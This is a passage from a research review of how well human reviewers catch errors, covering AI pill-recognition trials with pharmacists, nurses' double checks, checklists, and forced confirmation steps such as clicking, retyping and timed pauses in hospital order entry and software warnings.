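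The trial has too few cases in the second row to show whether displaying the AI's confidence protects against bad approvals. Lester and colleagues put more emphasis on this row. They conclude that showing confidence "acted as a safeguard" when the AI recommended accepting a wrong pill, because pharmacists caught 83.3% of those errors with the confidence chart and 76.7% without it. But each pharmacist saw only two such fills. Fifteen pharmacists made 30 decisions in each group, so the percentages appear to represent 25 catches with the chart and 23 without it. If the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 14 percentage points in favour of the plain boxes to about 27 in favour of the chart. The groups also differed in age, with pharmacists who saw the chart about seven years younger on average.

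In the same row, the two groups of pharmacists together caught the wrong pill in 48 of the 60 decisions where the AI had approved it. That is 80%, almost exactly the same as with no AI. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did far worse when the AI misled them. Sixty decisions about the same two photographs aren't enough to show that pharmacists resist automation bias, but they may have resisted it in this task because the evidence was already on the screen next to the AI's answer, and comparing the two images took a few seconds. They also had good reason to be suspicious of an AI that was wrong about a fifth of the time.

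Most of the confidence chart's apparent benefit seems to come from making pharmacists more willing to reject pills, rather than better at telling right pills from wrong ones. Weighting the rows by how often each situation came up, the overall catch rate is 90.5% with match boxes alone and 95.0% with the chart added, but the false rejection rate also rises from 4.6% to 7.6%. A rough signal-detection calculation puts sensitivity, the ability to tell right pills from wrong ones, at 2.5 without AI, 3.0 with boxes, and 3.1 with boxes and the chart. Lester and colleagues also suggest that the chart introduced doubt and made pharmacists more cautious. The extra caution could still be worthwhile where a wrong pill is dangerous and a second look takes little effort.

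### A quarter of the bottles were wrong

All of these rates come from a queue in which 24% of fills were wrong. The audits show that the true error rate before the final check is hard to estimate, but it must be far lower. If 3% of fills were wrong and pharmacists without AI kept the same catch and false rejection rates, only about a third of their rejections would be justified, compared with five in six in the trial. Their rates would probably change, though, because the low-prevalence effect should make them miss more wrong pills and reject fewer right ones.

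Pharmacists caught only 81.2% of such common errors, which is also odd because the older studies of seeded errors reported at least 93%. The photographs may explain some of the gap, since a pharmacist can't turn over a tablet in a picture, and the older studies used orders and medication carts. The median visit lasted about an hour, so the trial also couldn't show what happens once pharmacists are used to seeing the AI's green ticks.

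### Where the pharmacists looked

Tsai and colleagues tracked the eye movements of the same 30 pharmacists through their webcams. When AI advice was on screen, it drew 19% to 26% of their fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in detail. It also changed the order in which they looked. They started with the reference image in 74% of trials without AI, but looked first at the match boxes in about 42% of trials with it.

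The pharmacists still looked at the pills when they had AI advice. They fixated on the photograph of the filled bottle an average of 4.4 times per trial without AI, 4.3 times with match boxes and 5.1 times with the confidence chart as well. Nobody forced them to look, so this is modest evidence that reviewers will keep checking the original material when it is in front of them and quick to read. The finding may not apply to the laboratory record behind a renewal, which the pharmacist would have to open and search.

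Pharmacists also looked at the bottle photograph for longer when the AI's advice was unhelpful, spending a median of 1.30 seconds on it compared with 0.81 seconds when the advice was helpful. Attentive reviewers should slow down at unusual cases. But pharmacists might have spent longer on these photographs even without the AI, because its mistakes tended to involve pills that are hard to tell apart.

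The two papers reach nearly opposite conclusions about design from the same participants. Tsai and colleagues favour the plain match boxes, because the confidence chart may overload users and made them look at the bottle photograph for longer. Lester and colleagues favour the chart, partly because pharmacists who saw it reached decisions faster in every situation than those who saw only the boxes. Both timing results can be true, since total decision time includes more than the time spent looking at one photograph. With 15 people in each group, some of the difference in speed may also come from differences between the pharmacists themselves.

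### Advice that appears only on disagreement

A later trial from the same University of Michigan group, *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), varied the timing of the advice. Fifty pharmacists did 100 checks without AI, 100 with advice on the screen throughout, and 100 in which they answered first and saw a message only if the AI disagreed. The last arrangement is a kind of commit-first step, and it adds no reading when the pharmacist and the AI agree.

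The paper's outcome was trust, which pharmacists rated from 0 to 100 after each AI-assisted check, once they had learned whether they and the AI were right. Trust rose by about 3 points after a correct prediction and fell by about 16 after an incorrect one. It fell most, by about 18 points, when pharmacists accepted a correct fill and then received a message wrongly challenging their decision. It fell by about 16 points after the same mistake when the advice had been visible from the start. The two-point difference is small, and the wrongly challenged pharmacists had also been interrupted, so it isn't clear whether the challenge or the interruption caused the larger drop.

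Lower trust could make pharmacists check more carefully or dismiss the next message unread, and only accuracy data would show which. According to a registry record for what appears to be the same trial, reproduced on the website Syfrah, decision accuracy was one of the primary outcomes and the investigators posted results in November 2025. A search found no companion paper that reports those results.

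The trust paper does give the number of observations of each kind, which allows a partial reconstruction. The counts are approximate because they leave out the most extreme changes in trust. Among 1,045 wrong fills that the AI correctly identified as wrong, pharmacists had already rejected 950 (91%) before any message could appear. The message could have prevented at most the other 95 errors, and Kim and colleagues don't say how many pharmacists changed their answers when they saw it. Messages appeared 1,031 times, and in 837 cases (81%) the pharmacist's first answer had been right. The researchers had again lowered the AI's accuracy to about 79%. At its normal accuracy of 98.5%, the system would raise far fewer false alarms and might keep more of its users' trust.

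The table's two rows on the AI's own mistakes seem to be swapped. They list 90 correct fills that the AI rejected and 798 wrong fills that it approved, although the design included many more wrongly rejected fills than wrongly approved ones. If the rows are swapped, the AI approved 90 wrong fills, and pharmacists on their own rejected 68 of them (76%), compared with 91% of the wrong fills that the AI recognised. Pharmacists and the AI would then miss some of the same errors, as you'd expect if both struggle with pills that look alike. In this set of photographs, 93% of the AI's misidentifications confused two drugs of the same colour and shape.

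On that reading, the other 22 wrong fills went through without a message because the pharmacist and the AI had made the same mistake. *When Silence Signals Safety*, an editorial on AI that screens prescriptions, warns that people may take the absence of an alert as confirmation that an order is correct. Reviewing only the fills where the AI disagrees with the pharmacist would save most of the time needed to review every fill, but it can't catch errors that both miss.

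## Do second signatures and checklists catch more medication errors?

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a high-risk medicine and sign for it before a patient receives it. Much like someone who signs off an AI's recommendations, she is checking an answer that she didn't produce and that is usually right. Hospitals have worked this way for decades, so research on them can show what happens to a required check once it becomes routine.

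### Independent and primed checks

In an independent double check, a second person checks the order, the calculation and the medicine without knowing what the first person found. The check is primed if the second person already knows the first person's result. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) advises US hospitals on preventing medication errors. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* (2019) gives an example of priming: someone holds up a syringe and a vial and asks a colleague to confirm that the syringe contains five units of insulin.

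A second check catches more errors when it is independent of the first. If two people each catch 70% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 1 − (1 − 0.7)², or 91%. But if the second person tends to miss whatever the first one missed, the pair catches little more than 70%. Telling her the expected answer makes shared misses more likely, since people tend to see what they expect to see. She may also try less hard because a colleague has already checked, which psychologists call social loafing.

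*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) measured inspection effort directly. Volunteers searched images for rare targets, either alone or in pairs who inspected the same images in turn. Second inspectors who couldn't see their partner's marks showed no sign of loafing, but those who could see them searched for significantly less time than the first inspectors. The pairs still found more targets than people working alone, so a second inspection has some value even when the inspector can see the first one's marks.

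Cymek also describes an earlier document-checking experiment in which the second checker spent less time and missed more errors when the first checker was highly reliable, but not when the first checker was less reliable. This is a bad sign for AI review, because reviewers may likewise check less carefully when an AI is more accurate.

Two people can also miss the same error without speaking to each other. ISMP points out that a badly designed label may well mislead the second checker as well as the first. The outdated kidney score on the AI's panel would mislead two pharmacists as easily as one. A typical forced provenance review primes the reviewer in both ways, because the reviewer sees the AI's answer and then checks it against evidence the AI selected.

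### What nurses did when the rule required independence

In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) argues for ending mandatory double checks, based largely on her team's study at a children's hospital in Sydney. Observers shadowed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. To find errors, a reviewer compared the observations with the patients' charts without knowing which doses a second nurse had checked.

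Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses carried out a second check for 93.5% of them, but only 36 checks (1%) were independent. In the rest, one nurse told the other something about what the check should find. The policy described the independent procedure step by step and included a flow chart, so vague wording doesn't explain why so few checks were independent.

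The second checks made no detectable difference to the error rate. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 where the second check was missing or incomplete. These rates are high partly because the study counted departures from preparation instructions and hospital policy as errors. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Across the hospital, that added up to about 133 nurse-hours a day, excluding time spent looking for a colleague.

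Double checks looked more useful where policy left them optional. Nurses chose to have one for 26% of those 1,577 doses, and made 29 errors per 100 doses with a check compared with 37 without. Nearly all of these checks were primed too. Perhaps nurses asked for a check when they had a specific doubt, which a colleague who knew about it could resolve. But nurses who asked for a check were less likely to be multitasking, and they may have been more careful in general.

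The study can't show which explanation is right, because nobody assigned the checks at random. The researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, including multitasking, but they couldn't adjust for whether a nurse thought a dose was tricky. The comparison for mandatory checks has the same weakness. It relies on 231 doses without a full second check, and if nurses skipped the check mainly for easy doses, single checking would look better than it is. The 95% confidence interval is also wide, from 35% lower odds of an error with double checking to 21% higher odds. The 36 independent checks are far too few to show whether checking independently reduces errors.

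The study is therefore strong evidence that a rule requiring independent checks can lead to primed checks almost every time, but weaker evidence that primed checks achieve nothing.

### Trials of double checking

Koyama and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, searched for all the quantitative evidence and found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of those three, an observational study in Finland, found 56% lower odds of an error with double checking, which shows how widely the results of observational studies can differ. Randomised trials avoid the problem of nurses choosing which doses to check, but the three in the review each had a serious flaw. The review concluded that the evidence was insufficient.

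The oldest trial, from 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three wards for elderly patients in Australia. Nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses when they double-checked and 2.98 when they didn't, a difference of one error in roughly 1,160 doses. But the researchers counted errors from charts and incident reports. Westbrook's observers watched the nurses and recorded errors at more than 200 times the 1992 trial's rate. The settings and definitions differed, but the 1992 researchers probably missed most of the errors they were trying to count.

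Koyama and colleagues describe a trial of insulin injections that counted errors using anonymous self-reports in the double-checking group and a review of the records in the single-checking group. Self-reports miss many errors, so this comparison favoured double checking. Even so, the benefit was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the same nurse giving many injections.

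Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, planted errors in a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. Double checking raised detection of a wrong dose from 9% to 33%, and of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%. But the double-checked drug was insulin and the single-checked drug was midazolam, a sedative, and nurses may be warier of insulin regardless of the checking rule.

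ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* argues that the review was too pessimistic. It says that all seven studies that tested the effect found fewer errors with double checking, and that hospitals should keep independent checks for a few especially dangerous drugs. Seven results in the same direction would be some evidence that double checking works, but at least one of the seven doesn't obviously fit. In a study of 12 rural hospitals, nine of the ten errors under double checking reached the patient, compared with 16 of 23 under single checking.

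In a newer trial that addresses the question more directly, Westbrook's team had 82 nurses from two children's hospitals give medicines in two-hour simulations with planted errors. The nurses sometimes checked alone and sometimes in pairs required to check independently. They caught 66.3% of the errors alone and 77.7% with independent double checks. The formula above predicts 88.6% for pairs whose misses are unrelated, so the second check produced about half the predicted improvement.

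The whole gain came from experienced nurses, whose catch rate rose from 63.2% alone to 82.5% with a double check. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, it went from 73.0% to 67.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. Westbrook attributes the disappointing result to social loafing and writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs. But that figure describes an individual nurse's effort. Patient safety depends on the pair's combined catch rate, which was higher than that of nurses working alone.

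Independent checks can therefore help, at least in a simulation. But they took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines, and the nurses overwhelmingly said they couldn't check this way on a busy ward, which fits what the observers saw in Sydney.

Some hospitals are now considering dropping the requirement for a second signature. Westbrook cites a US children's intensive care unit that dropped it and saw no increase in errors over 40 months, though only reported errors were counted. In England, *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to remove the second signature from the electronic system in six hospital services, in preparation for a randomised trial.

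### What White's two checklists caught

A second checker may catch more errors if she knows exactly what to check. ISMP recommends checklists with very specific items, based on a 2010 simulation by White and colleagues. Ten nurses from an outpatient chemotherapy unit checked infusion pumps that another nurse, played by an actor, had programmed. Actors also played patients and interrupted the nurses. The researchers planted four types of error, and each nurse checked seven pumps with the unit's existing checklist and seven with a revised one.

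| Planted error | Instruction on the checklist | Old checklist | New checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pump settings wrong | Both: a separate item for each setting | 51 of 60 (85%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Wrong patient | Old: a note at the top of the form. New: an item to compare the armband with the drug label | 3 of 20 (15%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Drug label doesn't match the doctor's order | Both: check the label against the order | 9 of 20 (45%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
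| Order clinically wrong for the patient | Old: none. New: a general reminder to stop and ask whether the order makes sense | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The largest improvement was in catching wrong patients. The old form had a note at the top telling nurses to check the patient's armband, but they routinely ignored it. When the new form made this a step in the list and named what to compare, they caught 16 of the 20 wrong patients instead of three. The differences for pump settings and mismatched labels were not statistically significant, nor was the difference in time. Both versions took about two minutes.

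Nurses using the general reminder, which was printed with the word "STOP!", still missed all 30 clinically wrong orders. A nurse can catch a wrong armband by comparing two things in front of her, but to catch a wrong order, she has to compare it with what she knows about chemotherapy and the patient. White and colleagues suggest that people working mechanically through a list may be unable to switch to that kind of thinking when told to.

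The new checklist also failed to make the check more independent. The researchers had reordered it so that nurses would copy the pump's settings before seeing the prescription, but this didn't improve detection of wrong settings. They concluded that the change had only moved the confirmation bias to a later step, when the nurse compared her completed list with the prescription and expected the two to match.

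These results come from ten nurses in one session each, with far more errors than a real clinic would have. The paper also gives the old checklist's catch rate for pump settings as 90%, although 51 of 60 is 85%, and its overall totals don't match the counts for each type of error. The jump from three wrong patients caught to 16 and the two zeros are too striking for these problems to matter much, but smaller differences deserve little weight.

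The invented metformin renewal belongs in the last row of the table because the drug no longer suits the patient. A box reading "I confirm that this renewal is clinically appropriate" is much like the reminder that caught none of the 30 errors.

### What second pharmacists change

In *Evaluating the Impact of Pharmacist Dual Verification of Anticancer Therapy*, Stonerock, Clark and colleagues (2023) reviewed about 300,000 orders for cancer drugs at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, from January 2019 to June 2021. A second pharmacist verified each order after the first had done so, and changed 7,634 of them, or 2.6%.

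The three most common changes, just over half of the total, were to the infusion rate (1,962), the start time (1,219) and the note to pharmacy staff (777). An infusion rate can matter a great deal, but a new start time may only mean that an appointment moved. Most of the changes did not correct a dangerous dose, and second pharmacists changed the dose by more than 10% in 99 orders, about one in 3,000.

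The 2.6% figure could therefore make the second check look much better at preventing serious overdoses than it is. But 99 large dose changes in drugs this toxic could easily justify the work. Stonerock and colleagues conclude that the check may be valuable for a small proportion of orders, and they found that ten drugs accounted for more than half of the large dose changes.

The study recorded what second pharmacists changed but not what they missed, so it doesn't give a catch rate. Only one order in 3,000 had a large dose change, so the low-prevalence effect should be severe. The first pharmacist's approval may also have reassured the second. If the second pharmacists caught only half of the wrong doses, they missed another 99.

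### When reported errors rise

Checklists can increase the number of errors that staff report. Wat, Wesolowski and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the impact of an electronic chemotherapy order verification checklist*, studied 12 cancer infusion centres that gave pharmacists a standard electronic checklist for verifying chemotherapy orders. Pharmacists then reported errors at 2.4 times the earlier rate. Wat and colleagues hoped the checklist would lead to more "good catches", errors spotted before they reach a patient, and they present the rise as a success.

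A checklist may help pharmacists catch more errors, but voluntary reports can't show whether it does. The number of good catches reported per order is *bcq*, where *b* is the share of orders that are wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that pharmacists catch, and *q* is the share of catches they report. A checklist can increase this number by making pharmacists look harder, which raises *c*, or by reminding them to document what they find, which raises *q* but doesn't directly make patients safer.

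A catch rate can't exceed 100%, so it can rise 2.4-fold only if it starts below about 42%. If pharmacists were already catching more than that, as they did with wrong pills in the mock verifications, some of the increase must have come from fuller reporting or from a rise in errors. But their catch rate for chemotherapy orders could have been much lower, given how many clinical errors White's nurses missed.

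The numbers are also small, with reports from all staff rising only from 62 to 71. If other staff reported as many errors as before and the volume of orders didn't change, pharmacists went from about six reports to about fifteen. If pharmacists started with more than that, reports from other staff must have fallen. That would be more encouraging, because pharmacists may have been stopping errors that nurses used to find later.

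Better recording alone can sharply increase the number of reported incidents. *Root cause analysis of safety incidents in antineoplastic use in children* describes a hospital where staff reported seven incidents in 2019 and 34 in 2020, after the hospital began actively searching for them and logging them in a spreadsheet. The hospital treated almost the same number of patients in both years, so the better search is a much more plausible explanation than a fivefold rise in errors.

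An organisation that starts requiring reviewers to check an AI's inputs and reasoning could see a similar jump in recorded AI errors in the first month. To find out whether reviewers are catching more errors, it would need to plant comparable errors before and after the change.

### Attesting item by item

Splitting one signature into several attestations doesn't by itself lead to more checking. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* that studies often count a documented second check as compliance, whether or not it was independent. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids safely, staff performed a median of one of the seven double-check items. Fewer than half checked the dose, which was the most frequently performed item.

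Staff can also carry out a check and miss an error. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors could still have been corrected when nurses double-checked the drug, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had discussed the step that contained the error and approved it.

White's results suggest writing each checklist item as a comparison between two named things. For the metformin renewal, "compare the laboratory's latest kidney score with the minimum for this drug" would be better than the vague "kidney function reviewed". The more specific wording replaces a clinical judgement, at which White's nurses failed completely, with the kind of matching at which they caught about 80% of errors. The pharmacist also looks at evidence that the AI didn't choose, which makes her check more independent even though she already knows the AI's answer.

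A checklist only works for errors that somebody has foreseen, and covering more of them makes the list longer. The Oncology Nursing Society (ONS) cites 2024 US standards that name about ten things to verify before giving any cancer drug. Ten items at five seconds each would take up 50 of the 72 seconds the pharmacist has for a renewal. She would probably do better with two or three items chosen for the drug, such as the kidney score for metformin.

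## Does it matter whether the reviewer clicks, waits or retypes?

A well-worded checklist item helps only if the pharmacist makes the comparison. The software could have her click a box saying that she has, disable the approve button for a few seconds, or block her until she types something in. Hospitals have tried all three for a different purpose, to stop clinicians from ordering a drug or test for the wrong patient.

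### Adelman's trial of clicking and retyping

Wrong-patient orders are usually slips. A doctor switches between several patients' records, gets interrupted, and places the next order in whichever record is open. According to a study cited by AHRQ PSNet, a US patient safety site, more than 80% of these errors were due to frequent switching combined with interruptions.

Few people report placing an order for the wrong patient, so Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, searched ordering records for signs of these errors. Their retract-and-reorder measure counts each order that a clinician places for one patient, cancels within ten minutes, and places for a different patient within the next ten. When the researchers checked 223 such events with the clinicians involved, 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. They estimated that clinicians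 at four hospitals had placed 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009. Voluntary reports had previously suggested about nine a year at an average hospital, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*.

The researchers then randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups and followed 901,776 ordering sessions over about six months. One group got no prompt. Another saw the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen and had to click once to confirm them. The third had to retype the patient's initials, sex and age before they could reach the order screen.

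The click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and retyping reduced them by 41% (29% to 50%). Retyping was clearly better, and the click may have had almost no effect.

These percentages are roughly catch rates, because the events are rare. The real catch rates may have been somewhat higher, because about 24% of the counted events weren't wrong-patient orders and no identity check would have prevented them. If the number of those events stayed the same, retyping stopped about 54% of the actual wrong-patient orders and the click about 21%. But the measure only includes errors that clinicians noticed and corrected themselves, so it can't show whether retyping also prevented errors that nobody noticed.

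It isn't obvious why retyping works. A doctor in the wrong record could copy that patient's details from the screen and carry on, which may be why so many errors still got through. Part of the explanation may be the prompt itself. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a similar project at a hospital in the Bronx, where doctors said that the prompt made them realise they had the wrong patient before they had typed anything.

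The Bronx project required the patient's initials and year of birth. Over eight weeks, near misses in the emergency department fell 35%, from an average of 6.125 a week to 4. That is 32 events instead of an expected 49, a difference that could just about be due to chance. The department's share of all near misses in the hospital group also fell from 37% to 19%, which implies that near misses elsewhere rose from about 11 a week to 17. Because the number changed so much in places that had no prompt, eight weeks of data from one department add little to Adelman's trial.

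Retyping added 6.2 seconds to each ordering session in the Bronx at first, and 4.0 seconds for clinicians who were used to it. Adelman's version added 6.6 seconds, according to the same paper. At 6.6 seconds each, retyping something for all 400 of her renewals would take the pharmacist 44 minutes a shift.

### Does a forced wait work as well?

Retyping takes longer than clicking, so some of its benefit may come from the pause. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) studied a pause followed by a click in five New York emergency departments. At the start of each ordering session, a box showed the patient's name, birth date and record number, and clinicians couldn't close it for 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch.

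The pause's effect therefore falls between those of clicking and retyping in Adelman's study, although Green and colleagues compared periods before and after the change without randomising anyone. The result is also better than laboratory studies of rare targets would suggest, since penalising fast answers in those studies did little to reduce misses. One possible reason is that Green's clinicians had something specific to read while they waited.

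The effect mostly lasted: two years later, the rate of wrong-patient orders was still 24.8% lower than before the change. NEJM Journal Watch says the box added 2.1 minutes to a shift, and since clinicians spent an average of 4.2 seconds on it, they must have seen it about 30 times a shift. This is fairly good evidence that a prompt can keep working despite heavy repetition. Staff turnover may explain part of the lasting effect, though. According to The Hospitalist, resident physicians, who are still in training, placed 51% of the orders, and many of those working two years later had probably not been there at the start.

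Green and colleagues estimate that preventing one retract-and-reorder event took 1.5 hours of physician time, or nearly 1,300 viewings of the box. That seems like a lot of time to spend preventing an error that the clinician would have corrected within ten minutes anyway. The box is worth having only if it also prevents errors that clinicians would not have noticed.

Some evidence suggests that it does. The Bronx paper reports that Green's clinicians backed out of about one ordering session in 200 because they had selected the wrong patient. That is six or seven of these sessions for every measured event that the box prevented. Clinicians would have noticed many of the other wrong selections before placing an order, but a few could have gone uncaught.

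### Photographs and open records

Hospitals can also reduce wrong-patient orders without interrupting anyone. In *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020) examined 2.6 million orders from a Boston emergency department that had started photographing patients at registration. There were 133 retract-and-reorder events per 100,000 orders when the patient's photograph was on the screen and 186 when it wasn't. After adjustment for differences between patients, clinicians and shifts, the odds of such an event were 43% lower with a photograph, about the same reduction as Adelman found for retyping.

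Patients were not randomly assigned photographs, and the sickest were less likely to have one. Salmasian and colleagues argue that photographs probably caused the improvement, partly because the department's overall error rate began to fall when the campaign started. But photographs spread to roughly another 26% of orders over the year, which should have lowered the rate by about 14 events per 100,000 orders. The reported decline of 0.19 per 100,000 a month adds up to only about two, though the published unit may be wrong. Other data also suggest that photographs reduce errors. The odds of an error were 23% lower with a photograph across all of the hospital's orders, and 40% lower in a children's hospital system studied by Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*.

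A photograph is only a display, but it probably works because people recognise a wrong face without trying. A kidney score of 58 looks normal, so showing it to the pharmacist wouldn't have the same effect. Showing the test's age in large red type might come closer.

Another proposed way to prevent mix-ups is to stop clinicians from opening several records at once. US safety guidance recommended this in 2016, based on expert opinion and on clinicians' accounts of losing their place after interruptions. Adelman and others then compared a limit of one record with a limit of four in a trial with 3,356 clinicians (*Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*). The tighter limit didn't reduce wrong-patient orders.

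Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, explain that the guidance has dropped the limit and now recommends photographs more strongly. Clinicians restricted to one record had reported risky workarounds, such as using a colleague's login or giving orders verbally. A forced step can therefore fail even when it addresses a real cause of errors, so organisations should test one before making it compulsory.

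### What clinicians write when asked for a reason

Reviewers can get past a request for a written reason without giving one, though writing a reason should take more thought than retyping a few letters. Hospital software often prompts staff for a reason when they override a drug alert. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 37.7% of them and chose "physician approved override" from a menu for another 43.3%. They typed their own text for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

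Sensible-looking reasons can be almost as uninformative. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, the most common reason for an override was "will monitor as recommended", at 43.9%. Choosing it commits the clinician to monitoring but doesn't show that they weighed the risk. The researchers judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate. Clinicians chose "other" 98 times but gave an explanation in only 18 cases.

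Free text can still be useful to the people who maintain the software. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors who responded to a blood-pressure alert for patients with kidney disease left 98 comments. Some said that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, or that another doctor was responsible for the decision.

These results look much worse than those of Tao and colleagues, whose students accepted fewer flawed AI suggestions when they had to justify each choice. But the students wrote only eight justifications, and they had to justify accepting a suggestion as well as rejecting it. Clinicians have to give override reasons only when they disagree with the computer. If an AI sign-off system worked the same way, the pharmacist could approve the metformin with one click but would have to write an explanation to stop it, which would probably encourage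 rubber-stamping.

### An alert that was hard to get past

In a study described by Penn Medicine, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a much stronger barrier. The software blocked orders for the blood thinner warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that makes bleeding much more likely. To override the block, the clinician had to certify, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

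The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to this "nearly hard stop" or to the hospitals' usual procedure. The university's review board had initially rejected the trial because it thought the block was so certain to work that having a control group would be unethical. Clinicians gave up the order after 57.2% of alerts with the block, compared with 13.5% under the usual procedure. The board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the nearly-hard-stop group had waited too long for a drug they needed, though none came to harm.

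Strom's team counted every abandoned order as a success, but some patients need both drugs, including some people with HIV, so the 57.2% isn't the share of errors caught. The block made clinicians less willing to prescribe the combination, whether or not it was right for the patient. This would matter more in the pharmacist's queue, where 99% of renewals are correct. If getting past a block takes more effort than refusing the renewal, she will be tempted to refuse correct ones.

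### Swiping, typing and repetition

Experiments on software warnings compare these steps more directly. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues paid people online to review games, one of which appeared to need a Microsoft plugin. For some participants, the installation window named the publisher as "Miicr0s0ft". The researchers varied what people had to do before they could install the plugin.

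| Required step | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from "Microsoft" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53 of 87 (61%) | 64 of 101 (63%) |
| Click OK on a request to look at the publisher | 53 of 97 (55%) | 60 of 88 (68%) |
| Swipe the mouse across the publisher's name | 31 of 86 (36%) | 50 of 90 (56%) |
| Retype the publisher's name | 31 of 96 (32%) | 50 of 84 (60%) |

The click and retyping ranked in the same order as in Adelman's trial, and retyping hardly discouraged people from installing the genuine software. But reading the fake name didn't always stop people from installing the plugin. Of the 31 people who installed it after retyping the fake name, 23 could pick that name from a list afterwards. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the misspelling often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

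A second experiment, in which a game asked for access to files, was less encouraging. Retyping reduced the share of people who granted a dangerous request from 51% to 7%, but it also reduced the share who granted a harmless one from 57% to 23%. Only about 30 people retyped each request, so these figures are rough. Extending a forced delay from five seconds to ten lowered approval of dangerous and harmless requests by similar amounts, which suggests that the longer wait mainly put people off granting access.

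Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had people repeatedly dismiss the same window by clicking "yes". After two and a half minutes, a line of text in the window changed to an instruction to click "no". Only 14% of people with an ordinary window obeyed the instruction the first time it appeared, compared with 58% of those who had to swipe across the text and 73% of those who had to retype it.

In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), the group varied the number of repetitions. Busse, Fahl and colleagues repeated part of that experiment in *Replication* (2019). The table shows the share of people who noticed the instruction immediately, calculated from the counts Busse and colleagues give for both studies.

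| Windows dismissed before the change | Ordinary, 2014 | Swipe, 2014 | Ordinary, 2019 | Swipe, 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

In the 2014 experiment, repetition seemed to barely reduce the effectiveness of swiping or retyping. In the replication, people who swiped still did better than those with an ordinary window, but their performance dropped by a third within 20 repetitions, probably because they had learned to make the movement without reading the words. Retyping should be harder to do without reading when the text changes each time, but Busse and colleagues didn't test it. Retyping also stayed slow in the 2014 experiment, whereas people quickly got faster at swiping, which is why Bravo-Lillo's team preferred the swipe.

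Busse and colleagues also ran a version with 1,236 participants in which some could lose a bonus of up to 50 cents by accepting a message from an unknown sender. With money at stake, the share of wrong choices fell by 12 to 14 percentage points. All of these repetition experiments probably overstate how well the prompts work, since responding to the windows was the participants' only task and even the longest experiment lasted only minutes.

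### Slips and faulty reasoning

The order-entry results are hard to apply to AI review mainly because those clinicians already knew the right answer. A doctor who means to treat Mrs Jones needs only a glance at Mr Smith's name to see the mistake. The pharmacist has no kidney score in mind to compare with the AI's 58, so retyping the number would give her no reason to object.

Adelman's 41% is therefore a reasonable guide only to errors that a reviewer would recognise on sight. For example, an AI system might attach another patient's test results to a renewal, and retyping the name on the results could expose the mistake. For recommendations that rely on outdated evidence or a bad inference, the better comparison may be the clinically wrong orders, none of which White's nurses caught.

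The retract-and-reorder measure has the same limitation. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) published a framework for developing and validating such measures, and a pharmacy could easily count the AI renewals that its staff approve and then cancel. But the pharmacist would cancel the metformin only if she came to doubt it, so the count would leave out any wrong renewal she still believed was right.

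## Do forced reflection steps make diagnoses more accurate?

The pharmacist could catch the metformin error only by doubting a conclusion that looks sound. Doctors have the same problem when a first diagnosis seems to fit, and researchers have spent more than two decades looking for steps that would make doctors reconsider. In these studies, doctors check their own conclusions without AI.

### Croskerry's proposal

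The idea of cognitive forcing in medicine comes largely from Pat Croskerry of Dalhousie University. *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003) argues that thinking errors underlie most wrong diagnoses in emergency departments, and that doctors can learn to prevent these errors by monitoring their own thinking (metacognition). For example, because people tend to stop looking once they find one fracture on an X-ray, a doctor could make it a rule to search for a second.

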